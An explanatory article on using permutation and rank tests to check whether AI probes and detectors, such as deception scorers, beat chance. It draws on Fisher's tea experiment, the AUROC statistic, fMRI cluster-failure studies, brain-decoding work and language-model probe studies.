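# Testing whether AI probes and detectors beat chance with rank and permutation methods

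## How a rank becomes a measure of chance

A permutation test judges a result by recomputing it on shuffled copies of the same data. If the real result ranks near the top of the shuffled results, luck is a poor explanation for it. Statisticians developed the method in the 1930s, when the arithmetic was laborious, and it became routine once computers made shuffling fast. Researchers who build tools for reading or judging AI models now also use it to check whether those tools work at all.

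Many of the instruments are probes. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on those activations to predict some property, such as whether the input sentence is true. A detector is any procedure that gives each text, example or model a score and flags those that score high. A probe can serve as a detector, and so can a second language model that reads transcripts and rates them for signs of deception.

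Suppose a probe sorts true sentences from false ones and gets 75% right. With equal numbers of each, guessing gets 50% on average, but some guessers score higher by luck. The chance of reaching 75% this way depends on how many sentences there were, whether some were near-copies of others, and how many probes the researcher tried before reporting this one.

The null hypothesis is that the claimed effect does not exist, which here means that the labels "true" and "false" are unrelated to the activations. The null distribution is the spread of results that the same procedure gives when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is how often a result at least as good as the observed one occurs under the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.03 means that if there were no effect, about three studies in a hundred would do at least this well. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of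 being true, since that also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less.

### Eight cups of tea

The classic example comes from Ronald Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), which goes back to a 1935 book. Fisher imagined a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and presents them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each kind and has to pick out the four milk-first cups.

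If she cannot taste the difference, her chance of choosing the correct four cups is 1 in 70. She can choose four of the eight cups in succession in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways, but this counts each set of four 24 times, once for every order of choosing it. Dividing 1,680 by 24 gives 70 different sets, of which one is correct.

| Milk-first cups picked correctly | Sets of four | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
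|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 3 | 16 | 17/70 = 0.24 |
| 2 | 36 | 53/70 = 0.76 |
| 1 | 16 | 69/70 = 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 = 1.00 |

A perfect score has a p-value of 0.014. Three right out of four has a p-value of 0.24, because the p-value also counts the better result. Fisher justified including it with a thought experiment. If the counts were reversed, with 1 set giving three right and 16 giving four right, three right would be rare but would not be evidence of skill, because guessers would get four right more often. Three right in each group of four is 75% of the cups, so about a quarter of guessers score at least 75% on eight items with four of each kind.

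The size of the experiment limits what it can show. With six cups there are 20 possible sets, so even a perfect score only just reaches 0.05. With twelve cups there are 924, and if the lady mixes up one cup of each kind, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is still only 37/924, or about 0.04.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how tea tastes or how tasters behave, because the order of the cups is random. Cups differ in many ways besides the milk, such as the thickness of the china and the temperature of the tea. Fisher thought it hopeless to equalise everything, so he relied on randomisation. Suppose a quirk of the china makes the lady certain to pick one particular set of four cups. The experimenter's random draw still had exactly 1 chance in 70 of putting the milk first in those four, so the p-value is still valid. Without the random draw, it can be wrong. If every milk-first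 cup also got sugar, a taster who couldn't detect the milk order would separate the two groups perfectly by the sugar and then name them correctly half the time, which Fisher gave as 35 chances in 70.

### From counting to ranking

Eight cups allow a full count. A hundred true and a hundred false sentences do not, since there are about 9 × 10^58 ways to hand out the labels. The analyst takes a random sample of them. The recipe is to compute the result on the real data, shuffle the labels, repeat every step that used the labels (including the training of the probe, if the probe learned from them), and record the new result. After B shuffles,

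p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

This works because of exchangeability, the property that reordering a set of items would not change their joint probability. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, give the argument in general form. Suppose the labels really have nothing to do with the scores. Then an assistant could secretly shuffle the labels once before handing over the data, and every possible data set would be exactly as probable as before. But after that secret shuffle the "real" labelling is just one more random arrangement, drawn in the same way as the B arrangements that the analyst draws later. The B + 1 results are therefore exchangeable, and the real one is equally likely to land in any position when they are ranked. With 20 shuffles there are 21 positions. The real result comes top with probability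 1/21 and lands in the top two with probability 2/21. Any statistic will do, and no bell curve enters the argument. (Ties can only push the p-value up, because the formula counts them against the claim.)

The added one counts the real result itself, which under the null hypothesis is as much a product of chance as any shuffle. Much software has left it out. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this makes a test reject true null hypotheses too often. If b of the B shuffles match or beat the real result, the plain fraction b/B is a good estimate of the null rate, but it is too small to use as a p-value. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, both b = 0 and b = 1 pass, so the test raises a false alarm in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. With the added one,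 only b = 0 passes, and the rate falls to 4.8%.

The plain fraction can also be exactly zero, which is impossible in a full count because the real arrangement is always included. Phipson and Smyth were writing for geneticists, who run thousands of such tests. With 30,000 genes, 1,000 shuffles for each and no real effect anywhere, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) supplies proofs and conditions for Phipson and Smyth's formulas, and restates the remedy as counting the unshuffled data as one of the shuffles.

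With B draws, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(B + 1). Twenty draws can therefore reach 0.048 but not 0.01. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 draws, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. The number of possible arrangements also sets a limit. Four items of each kind can be arranged in only 70 ways, and a long run of random shuffles will keep reproducing the real arrangement, so the p-value can't settle below 1/70 however many are run. For the same reason, the formula is slightly too cautious when draws can repeat. Phipson and Smyth calculate that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when the statistic has 1,000 possible values.

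### AUROC counts won pairs

To measure a detector's accuracy, we have to choose a cut-off that reduces its scores to yes or no, which discards information. The usual summary that avoids a cut-off is AUROC. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Lowering the cut-off step by step from the highest score traces the curve. Each time the cut-off passes a positive example, the curve goes up by one over the number of positives. Each time it passes a negative, the curve moves right by one over the number of negatives, adding a strip of area whose height is the share of positives that scored higher than that negative. The strips add up to the share of positive-negative pairs in which the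 positive scored higher. The number of such pairs is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to compare two groups by ranks, so AUROC = U/(n1 × n2) for groups of size n1 and n2. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits the identity to Hanley and McNeil in 1982.

A detector might give four deceptive texts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest texts the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive texts score higher than 4, 4, 3 and 2 of the honest ones, respectively. The deceptive text therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. That would look respectable in a table of results.

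There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight scores belong to the deceptive texts, the same number as with the tea. With the scores numbered from 1 (lowest) to 8, seven of these arrangements win at least 13 of the 16 pairs: 5-6-7-8 (16 pairs), 4-6-7-8 (15), 3-6-7-8 and 4-5-7-8 (14 each), and 2-6-7-8, 3-5-7-8 and 4-5-6-8 (13 each). The real arrangement is 3-5-7-8, which wins 13, so p is 7/70, or 0.10. An analyst who would also have accepted a detector that ranked the texts backwards has to count the seven mirror-image arrangements too, which raises p to 0.20. With eight texts, the detector would have to win at least 15 pairs, an AUROC of 0.94, to get p below 0.05, even when testing in only one direction.

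A cut-off discards the order of the scores on each side of it. If a detector flags the four highest scores in this example, three of them belong to deceptive texts. That is an accuracy of 75%, for which the tea table gives a p of 0.24. With AUROC as the statistic, the same eight scores gave a p of 0.10. Both tests are valid, but the analyst has to choose between them before seeing which gives the better result.

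### What the formula-based tests assume

A parametric test takes its null distribution from an assumed formula. For accuracy, this is usually the binomial, which treats each item as a separate coin toss with a known chance of success. Fisher described a design that meets this assumption, in which a coin toss decides whether each cup gets milk first, so the number of milk-first cups is random. By guessing, the lady would then have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right and a 9 in 256 chance, or 0.035, of getting at least seven right, so she could make one mistake and still pass at the 5% level. Fisher still preferred the design with four cups of each kind, because coin tosses would occasionally make all the cups alike and leave her nothing to compare.

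Independence is the assumption that usually fails. By the binomial formula, 75 right out of 100 has a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. But if the 100 items are 20 questions in five wordings each, and the probe responds the same way to every wording of a question, there are really 15 successes in 20 trials, and the p-value is 0.02. A permutation test also goes wrong if the analyst shuffles the 100 labels individually. Only whole questions are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so the five labels of a question have to move together.

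The t test, the standard way to compare two averages, divides the difference in means by an estimate of its standard error and uses a table to convert the ratio to a p-value. The table is exact if both groups come from normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread, and it becomes a fair approximation in large samples. On the eight scores above, the difference in means is 0.25. The t test gives p = 0.08, and a permutation test on the same difference gives p = 0.10. That gap is too small to change a conclusion, but brain-imaging researchers ran both kinds of test on data with no effect and found that the gap can be much larger.

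A formula can also put the centre of the null distribution in the wrong place. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe an example from research on the "hot hand" in basketball. In 1985 Gilovich and two co-authors had Cornell players take 100 shots each and compared each player's success after a run of hits with the success after a run of misses. They used a t test, which centres the null distribution at zero, and found no hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo pointed out in 2018 that the expected difference in a short random sequence is below zero, because selecting the shots that follow a streak biases the comparison. Shuffling each player's hits and misses builds that bias into the null distribution, and doing so reversed the conclusion. Ritzwoller and Romano found that the reversal depended entirely on one shooter with a p-value of 0.0008, and that without that shooter the data do not suffice to reject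 chance.

### What the permutation test assumes

Permutation tests rely on the assumption that, under the null hypothesis, both groups come from the same distribution. Only then does shuffling labels between them leave the probabilities unchanged. The null hypothesis is therefore that the two distributions are equal in average, spread and shape. Researchers usually want to conclude something narrower, such as that one group has a higher mean or that AUROC exceeds 0.5. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, showed that the test can reject far too often when the quantity of interest is equal but the distributions differ. In one simulation, they drew 401 values from each of two normal distributions with the same median and different spreads, and tested for a difference in medians at the 5% level. The ordinary permutation test rejected in 22% of runs,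 and larger samples did not fix the problem.

Take a difference in means, where group one has m items and variance v1, and group two has n items and variance v2. The true variance of the difference is v1/m + v2/n, but in large samples the variance across shuffles is v1/n + v2/m. Shuffling in effect swaps the sample sizes. The two expressions agree if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances, and otherwise they can differ a great deal. For example, suppose 50 deceptive transcripts have scores with a standard deviation of 3, and 500 ordinary ones have scores with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The true variance is 0.182 and the shuffled one is 0.038, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 23% of the time. If the larger group has the wider spread instead, the test almost never rejects, so it would also miss most real differences. *t-tests, non-parametric tests,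 and large studies* notes that groups with different averages usually differ in spread too.

Equal group sizes don't make the usual AUROC test reliable when the groups differ in spread. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two groups of 1,000, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The true AUROC is 0.5. Across 10,000 runs, the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, compared with 0.0129 from the usual formula, which assumes identical distributions. The variation is larger because the narrow group sits almost at a single point, so AUROC is close to the share of the wide group that falls on one side of zero. That share varies like the share of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. A one-sided test at the 5% level that relies on the usual formula would reject roughly 9% of the time.

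Grendár concludes that textbooks misstate the null hypothesis of the Mann-Whitney test, and that it "actually tests" whether AUROC is 0.5. This is right about what the test can detect, since Van Dantzig proved in 1951 that with enough data it finds any departure of AUROC from 0.5, and at strict significance levels nothing else. But the ordinary p-value can be wrong even when AUROC is 0.5, as Grendár's own simulation shows, so Grendár derives a new variance formula. Chung and Romano's companion paper, *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016), makes the opposite complaint, that the test is exact for identical distributions but can fail for AUROC = 0.5 at any sample size, and that economists have misused it as a result.

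Chung and Romano's remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error and recomputing both in every shuffle. In large samples, the real and shuffled versions then follow the same standard normal curve even if the spreads differ. If the distributions are identical, the test stays exact for any sample size. In the simulation with 401 values per group, studentising reduced the rejection rate from 22% to 5.3%. With five values per group the rate was still 8%, so the correction needs larger samples. Neubert and Brunner developed a studentised test for AUROC, and *Permutation Based Confidence Intervals for the AUC* proves that it keeps its error rate in large samples. A similar precaution applies when comparing a classifier's AUROC between two groups of people. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) reports that the unstudentised test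 is invalid there if the groups differ in their share of positives.

The choice between the plain test and the studentised one depends on the claim. Saying that a probe's scores carry some information about the labels means only that the two score distributions differ, so the plain test is enough. The studentised test is needed if a researcher claims that deceptive texts score higher.

### Chance by design and chance by choice

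In the tea experiment, the experimenter drew one arrangement at random from a recorded set of 70, so the 1 in 70 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which outcomes are comparable. Chance is fixed by design in this sense whenever the people who produced the data made a random draw that bears on the claim and recorded the other possible draws.

Shuffling the labels of found data follows the same procedure as shuffling randomly assigned labels, but nobody assigned these labels at random, so exchangeability has to be assumed. If the true sentences in a collection happen to be longer than the false ones, a probe that responds only to length will score better on the real labels than on nearly every shuffled set. The test then correctly shows that scores and labels are related, but it doesn't show whether the probe responds to truth or to length.

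Other studies have nothing natural to shuffle. A researcher has one trained network, or one direction in the space of activations that seems to stand for honesty, or one circuit (a small set of a network's components that supposedly does a particular job), and wants to know whether it is special. Researchers commonly compare it with a reference family, which is a set of random substitutes they choose, such as networks with random weights. The same formula then turns the real object's rank into a p-value. But Phipson and Smyth point out, for simulated data in general, that the method depends on being able to generate data under the null hypothesis. With a reference family, the only null hypothesis that fits is that the real object is one more draw from the family, and the p-value is exact only for that hypothesis. Often nobody believed that hypothesis to begin with. For example, a direction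 fitted to examples of honest and dishonest text is not a random direction, so we learn little by rejecting the hypothesis that it is one.

The rank is still useful if read as a percentile: this direction does better than 99 of 99 random ones. But the percentile depends on how the random directions are drawn. Suppose the direction beats all 99 drawn evenly from every possible angle, but only 80 of 99 drawn to vary in the way the network's activations do. The formula gives the same direction a p-value of 0.01 against the first set and 0.20 against the second. When a paper reports such a p-value, the choice of random directions usually deserves the most scrutiny.

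### Many candidates, paired data and small effects

If ten people who cannot taste the difference each take the tea test, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 13%, compared with 1.4% for one person. Fisher allowed for repeating the experiment, as long as the calculation included the failures as well as the successes. A researcher who tries a probe on every layer of a network and reports the best layer has the same problem, and there are several standard corrections for it.

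Max-T corrects for choosing the best of many candidates. For each shuffle, the analyst recomputes every candidate's result and keeps only the largest. The analyst then ranks the best real result among these shuffled maximums. Because each shuffle applies to all the candidates at once, the method accounts for any overlap between them.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

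The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. It finds the largest position i in the sorted list at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/k, and every result up to that position is reported. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and when they have some kinds of positive dependence.

Of the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.045 and 0.3, four are significant at the 0.05 level without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Holm. The number of shuffles also matters because it limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 candidates, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 shuffles per candidate. Max-T makes a single comparison, so it can reach 0.05 with 19 shuffles.

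The sign-flip test is a permutation test for paired data, such as the scores of two detectors on the same texts. It takes the difference within each pair, repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, and ranks the real average difference among the averages this produces. The test assumes that under the null hypothesis each difference is as likely to be +x as −x. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that a test of the average is still approximately valid in large samples without that symmetry. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which occurs when all five differences have the same sign.

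A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. The AUROC of 0.81 in the example had a p-value of 0.10 with four texts of each kind. With 40 of each, the same AUROC would have a p-value below 1 in 100,000. An AUROC of 0.51 with 10,000 texts of each kind has a p-value of about 0.007, even though a detector that ranks a deceptive text above an honest one only 51 times in 100 is useless. A large p-value also doesn't establish that there is no effect. Fisher wrote that an experiment can disprove the null hypothesis but never prove it, and a test on eight texts could easily miss a detector that ranks the deceptive text higher in four pairs out of five.

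## Brain imaging: both kinds of test run on data with no effect

When a formula and a permutation test give different p-values for the same data, we usually can't tell which is more accurate, because we don't know whether the effect is real. Brain-imaging researchers avoided this problem by running the standard analyses thousands of times on scans with no effect in them and counting the false positives.

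The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small boxes called voxels, and the analyst usually tests each one.

### A dead salmon

In the poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotion each person was feeling. They compared the scans taken during the photographs with those taken during rest, testing each voxel at p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance at that threshold, and neighbouring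 voxels tend to pass together because they share noise, so 16 is not very surprising.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two corrections, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and one that limited the familywise error rate, which is the chance of even one false finding anywhere in the brain. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. Bennett and colleagues' journal version also surveyed fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008. Depending on the journal, only 60% to 75% of the papers had corrected for multiple tests.

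### Three million analyses of resting brains

A scan of one fish can't show how often an analysis goes wrong. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) measured this in *Cluster failure*. They took scans of 499 healthy people who had done no task in the scanner, and ran about 3 million group analyses on them as if there had been a task.

The researchers made the null hypothesis true in two ways. For two-group tests, they drew healthy people at random, split them into two groups and looked for a difference. For one-group tests, they invented a timetable of activity and rest, such as 10 seconds of each, and looked for brain regions that followed it. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings and counted how many produced any significant result. At a nominal familywise rate of 5%, about 50 in 1,000 should. If the analyses were independent, sampling error would put most counts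 between 36 and 64.

Most fMRI papers tested clusters instead of single voxels. The analyst keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, usually p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and tests whether any cluster is larger than expected by chance. The three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, tested this with an assumed model of the noise. The permutation test instead reassigns people to groups at random, recomputes the whole brain map and records its largest cluster. This is the max-T correction with cluster size as the statistic.

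The parametric packages kept the familywise error rate at or below 5% for single voxels, but their rates were much higher for clusters. Nichols's blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx, 2016) summarises the cluster rates as 50% or more with the 0.01 threshold, and as much lower but almost always above 5% with the 0.001 threshold. The worst combination of settings reached 70%. The permutation test stayed close to 5% for voxels and, in two-group tests, for clusters.

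An earlier version of the study, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson's *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), also tested a popular rule of thumb, which accepts any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres at p < 0.001. The salmon's cluster would have met this rule. With most of the software, 50% to 90% of the analyses found a cluster that met the rule.

The permutation test was almost certain to pass in the two-group comparison, because the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, making every regrouping as probable as the one they used. The informative results are the failures of the parametric methods and the results of the one-group tests, which involved no randomisation.

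### The assumption that failed

The problem was in how neighbouring voxels vary together, not in the bell curve. Eklund and colleagues compared the scores of individual voxels with their theoretical distribution, and the two matched well in all but one of the programs.

How large a cluster chance can produce depends on how quickly the correlation in the noise fades with distance. The formulas behind SPM and FSL assume that it follows a particular bell-shaped curve and fades at the same rate everywhere in the brain. The researchers checked the first assumption by shifting each brain map by 1 to 20 millimetres and correlating it with the original. The real correlations had a much longer tail than the bell-shaped curve they drew for comparison, which falls to about 0.14 at 10 millimetres and practically zero at 20. If distant voxels still share noise, they cross the threshold together more often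 than the formulas predict, and chance produces larger clusters.

This probably explains why the 0.01 threshold did so much worse. A lax threshold produces broad clusters, whose size depends on the long-range correlations that the formula gets wrong. The noise was also smoother in some regions than in others, which violates the second assumption. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region deep in the middle of the brain.

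Shuffling avoids both assumptions because each person's map moves as a unit. Whatever correlations the noise has, the shuffled data have them too.

FSL's FLAME1, the program whose voxel scores didn't match the theory, often had a cluster error rate below 5%, but this was because a second error offset the one that raised the rate. FLAME1 estimates how much people differ in their response and doesn't let the estimate fall below zero. In resting data the true difference is zero, so the estimate can only err upwards, which makes the scores too small. People do respond differently to a real task, so the two errors may not offset each other there.

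### Where the permutation test missed

A one-group test has no group labels to shuffle, so the permutation version randomly flips the sign of each person's whole map. It therefore relies on the errors being symmetric around zero. In the 2015 version of the study, this test's false positive rate differed from the intended rate mainly for scans from Beijing, with two of the four invented timetables. Nichols thought asymmetric errors were the likely cause. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) cites the same problem in scans from Oulu as a reason for using only two-group tests there.

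A small example shows how asymmetry distorts the false alarm rate. Suppose each person's value is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so the true average is zero. In 12% of samples of 20 people, all 20 values are +1, and only about one sign pattern in a million gives an average as high. A test for a positive average at the 5% level therefore gives a false alarm 12% of the time, while a test for a negative average does so only about 1% of the time.

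Ritzwoller and colleagues' large-sample guarantee helps little here, because 20 people is a small sample and the size of the largest cluster is not an average. In a follow-up, *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) brought the error rates back to 5% by testing in both directions and cleaning noise such as breathing and heartbeat out of the scans.

### The correction and the replies

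*Cluster failure* originally said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, and newspapers repeated the figure, which was roughly the number of all fMRI papers. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying it concerned interpretation, not fact, but then agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and weakly significant results.

Nichols's post gives a rough estimate of how many papers the problem affects. Of 40,000 papers, about 80% contain original data, 59% of those correct for multiple tests, and 79% of those use clusters, which leaves about 15,000. About 3,600 of these (24%) used a preliminary threshold of 0.01 or laxer. Nichols didn't call them wrong, since a strong effect would still be significant with a more accurate p-value. By the same figures, about 13,000 papers made no correction for multiple tests. This is the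 problem the salmon scan demonstrated, and it affects far more of the literature.

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, also replied, in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, that cluster tests fail "when, and only when" the preliminary threshold is low. They called this well known, because the formulas are approximations that hold only at high thresholds. Their claim is mostly right, though the error rates at a threshold of 0.001 also tended to exceed 5%. AFNI's developers, Robert Cox and four colleagues, agreed in 2017 that the assumed shape of the correlations was wrong, but objected that the 70% error rate was the worst of thousands of results. They added a longer-tailed noise model and permutation tests to their software.

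Scott Slotnick questioned the data, arguing that resting brains are active, so resting scans are not free of signal. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson answered in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017) that the same background activity is present as noise in task scans. They had also randomly split a uniform group of people who performed a task into two, and found the same false positive rates. This seems to answer his objection for two-group tests, since a random split guarantees no true difference between the groups, whatever the brains are doing.

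Another objection is to the use of the familywise rate, under which an analysis fails if it contains one false cluster, even alongside ten real ones. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) reanalysed the task studies in *Cluster failure* using the false discovery rate and found that most of the clusters originally reported as significant were trustworthy. Both results can hold because the task studies had real effects and the resting scans had none.

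### Decoding noise at 70%

Brain researchers also train classifiers on recordings of brain activity to tell what a person saw, intended or did. These decoders are forerunners of AI probes that use data from voxels or electrodes instead of a network's activations. When there were two equally common classes, many researchers treated any accuracy well above 50% as a success.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 data sets of random numbers, divided each into two arbitrary classes and tested three common kinds of classifier on samples of 24 to 500 items. With small samples, some accuracies reached 70% or more. They then used real brain recordings from four volunteers and four epilepsy patients, taken just before each trial began. They labelled the volunteers' recordings arbitrarily and the patients' recordings by the upcoming event, which brain activity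 could not yet reflect. Accuracies again strayed far from 50% when there were few trials.

When there is no effect, a two-class decoder's accuracy averages about 50% at any sample size, and the spread around that average shrinks as the sample grows. Combrisson and Jerbi put this less clearly, saying that the 50% level holds only for infinite samples. Their binomial table gives the accuracy that a decoder has to exceed for p < 0.05. The last column converts this to the smallest passing score.

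| Test items | Accuracy to exceed | Smallest passing score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 15 right (75%) |
| 40 | 62.5% | 26 right (65%) |
| 100 | 58% | 59 right (59%) |
| 200 | 56% | 113 right (56.5%) |
| 500 | 53.6% | 269 right (53.8%) |

### Why cross-validation breaks the binomial test

The table treats the items as independent coin tosses. Small studies rarely meet this assumption, because they have too little data for a separate test set and use cross-validation instead. The analyst divides the items into, say, ten parts called folds, trains the decoder on nine, tests it on the tenth, and rotates until every item has been tested once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single item.

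With 100 items and ten folds, each decoder trains on 90 items, and any two decoders share 80 of their training items. Each item also helps train the decoders that are tested on the other folds. A chance pattern across the whole data set can therefore cause many test items to be classified correctly together, so the overall accuracy varies more than it would with 100 separate coin tosses.

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, measured the consequences. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with 30, 50 or 100 items, random features and random labels. They repeated every scheme except leave-one-out ten times with different folds and averaged the results. At a nominal 5%, the two tests had these false positive rates:

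| Cross-validation scheme | Binomial test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The binomial test errs in both directions because dependence makes the accuracy vary more, while averaging over ten different divisions of the data makes it vary less. With two folds, the accuracy varies less than coin tosses would, and with five folds the two effects happen to cancel. The binomial test's false positive rate also depends on the number of features. With leave-one-out and 100 items, the rate for another classifier fell from 13% with 40 features to 2% with 10,000. The permutation test's rate stayed at 4% to 5% throughout, because the test repeats the whole cross-validation after every shuffle. The binomial formula was correct when the researchers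 tested the decoder on an independent data set.

Combrisson and Jerbi found that binomial and permutation thresholds were close on their noise data, though the permutation thresholds were slightly stricter in small samples. This difference is consistent with the binomial test having a true error rate of 7%. They cite Noirhomme and colleagues' results as a reason to avoid the binomial formula with fewer than about 100 items.

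Noirhomme and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from 16 patients with severe brain damage. Each patient heard four words in random order and had to count how often a target word came up. If a decoder could pick out the target from a patient's brain waves, that would be evidence that the patient was following instructions, which matters for diagnosing consciousness. Each patient had 14 trials, and chance accuracy was 25%. The decoder was right on 7 trials for two patients and on 8 for a third. All three results passed the binomial test, with p-values of about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. The permutation test gave p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one passed. No patient's result remained significant after a false discovery rate correction for testing 16 people.

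In another data set, the binomial test was stricter. A decoder separated 14 patients with Parkinson's disease from 15 healthy people using brain scans taken while they imagined themselves walking. Its best accuracy on whole-brain data was 62%, which was significant by the permutation test but below the 66% that the binomial test required.

### What carries over to AI probes

AI researchers can avoid some of these difficulties. A language model can process thousands of sentences in minutes, whereas scanning a person is slow and expensive, so researchers often have enough data for a separate test set and do not need cross-validation. They can also easily make data without an effect by shuffling a probe's labels or randomising the network's weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The search problem remains, because a network has many layers and positions to probe,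 much as a brain has many voxels.

Dependence between test items is a problem for probes too, and more data may not fix it. Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 true and false sentences from 50 templates, 200 from each, and the probe's successes on sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the accuracy is then about 21 times what the binomial formula gives (1 + 199 × 0.1). The 10,000 sentences are equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the accuracy needed for p < 0.05 rises from 50.8% to about 53.8%. The researcher needs more templates rather than more sentences from the same ones, because with 50 templates and this correlation the equivalent number can never exceed 500.

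## Probes compared with shuffled labels

A permutation test of a probe has to repeat, on shuffled labels, everything the researcher did with the real ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) describes a small permutation test. Zhao built a set of 636 short sentences and scored each from −5 for despair to +5 for compassion and peace. Zhao then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from a language model's activations and measured its R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, on sentences outside the training set.

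Zhao made 20 random splits of the sentences, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the probe's R² across them to get the result for the original labels. Zhao then shuffled the labels among the sentences 200 times, and each time retrained and retested the probe on the same 20 splits.

Zhao compared probes with shuffled labels for five models. On the real labels, the probes had an R² between 0.63 and 0.79. Each of these scores was higher than the scores from all 200 shuffles, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest value that 200 shuffles allow.

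Researchers can easily repeat too little of their procedure after a shuffle, because they often use the labels before they train the final probe. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Zhao chose layer 24 after a preliminary sweep had shown that it matched the labels best. The shuffles, as Zhao describes them, start from layer 24 and don't repeat the sweep, so only the real score benefited from the choice of layer. Suppose a useless probe's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a researcher reports the best of 24 layers. If the layers were independent, the best one would average about 0.60 and would pass a single-layer test at the 5% level 71% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true inflation is smaller, but the researcher has to rerun the sweep after every shuffle to measure it. Zhao's conclusion still holds, because an R² of 0.78 is far too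 high for a choice among layers to explain, and the other four models involved no such choice.

The same applies to the penalty that keeps a linear probe's weights small, unless it is fixed in advance. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, choose the penalty by nested cross-validation. Before testing a probe on one fold, they try eight penalties on the other four and keep the best. The test fold doesn't influence the choice, so the real score is not inflated. A permutation test would still have to repeat the choice after each shuffle, because the training labels affect it.

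### Refitting the probe or keeping its predictions

A researcher with a separate test set can save computation by training once, keeping the predictions and shuffling only the test labels. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) did this in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. One volunteer silently repeated the names of the digits 0 to 9 as they appeared on a screen, in 12 runs of 1,000 trials, 100 per digit. The researchers trained a small neural network on ten runs, used the eleventh to choose its size and decide when to stop training, and tested it on the twelfth. They held out whole runs because slow changes in the body make neighbouring trials alike, which would raise the accuracy of a network tested on trials from the runs it trained on.

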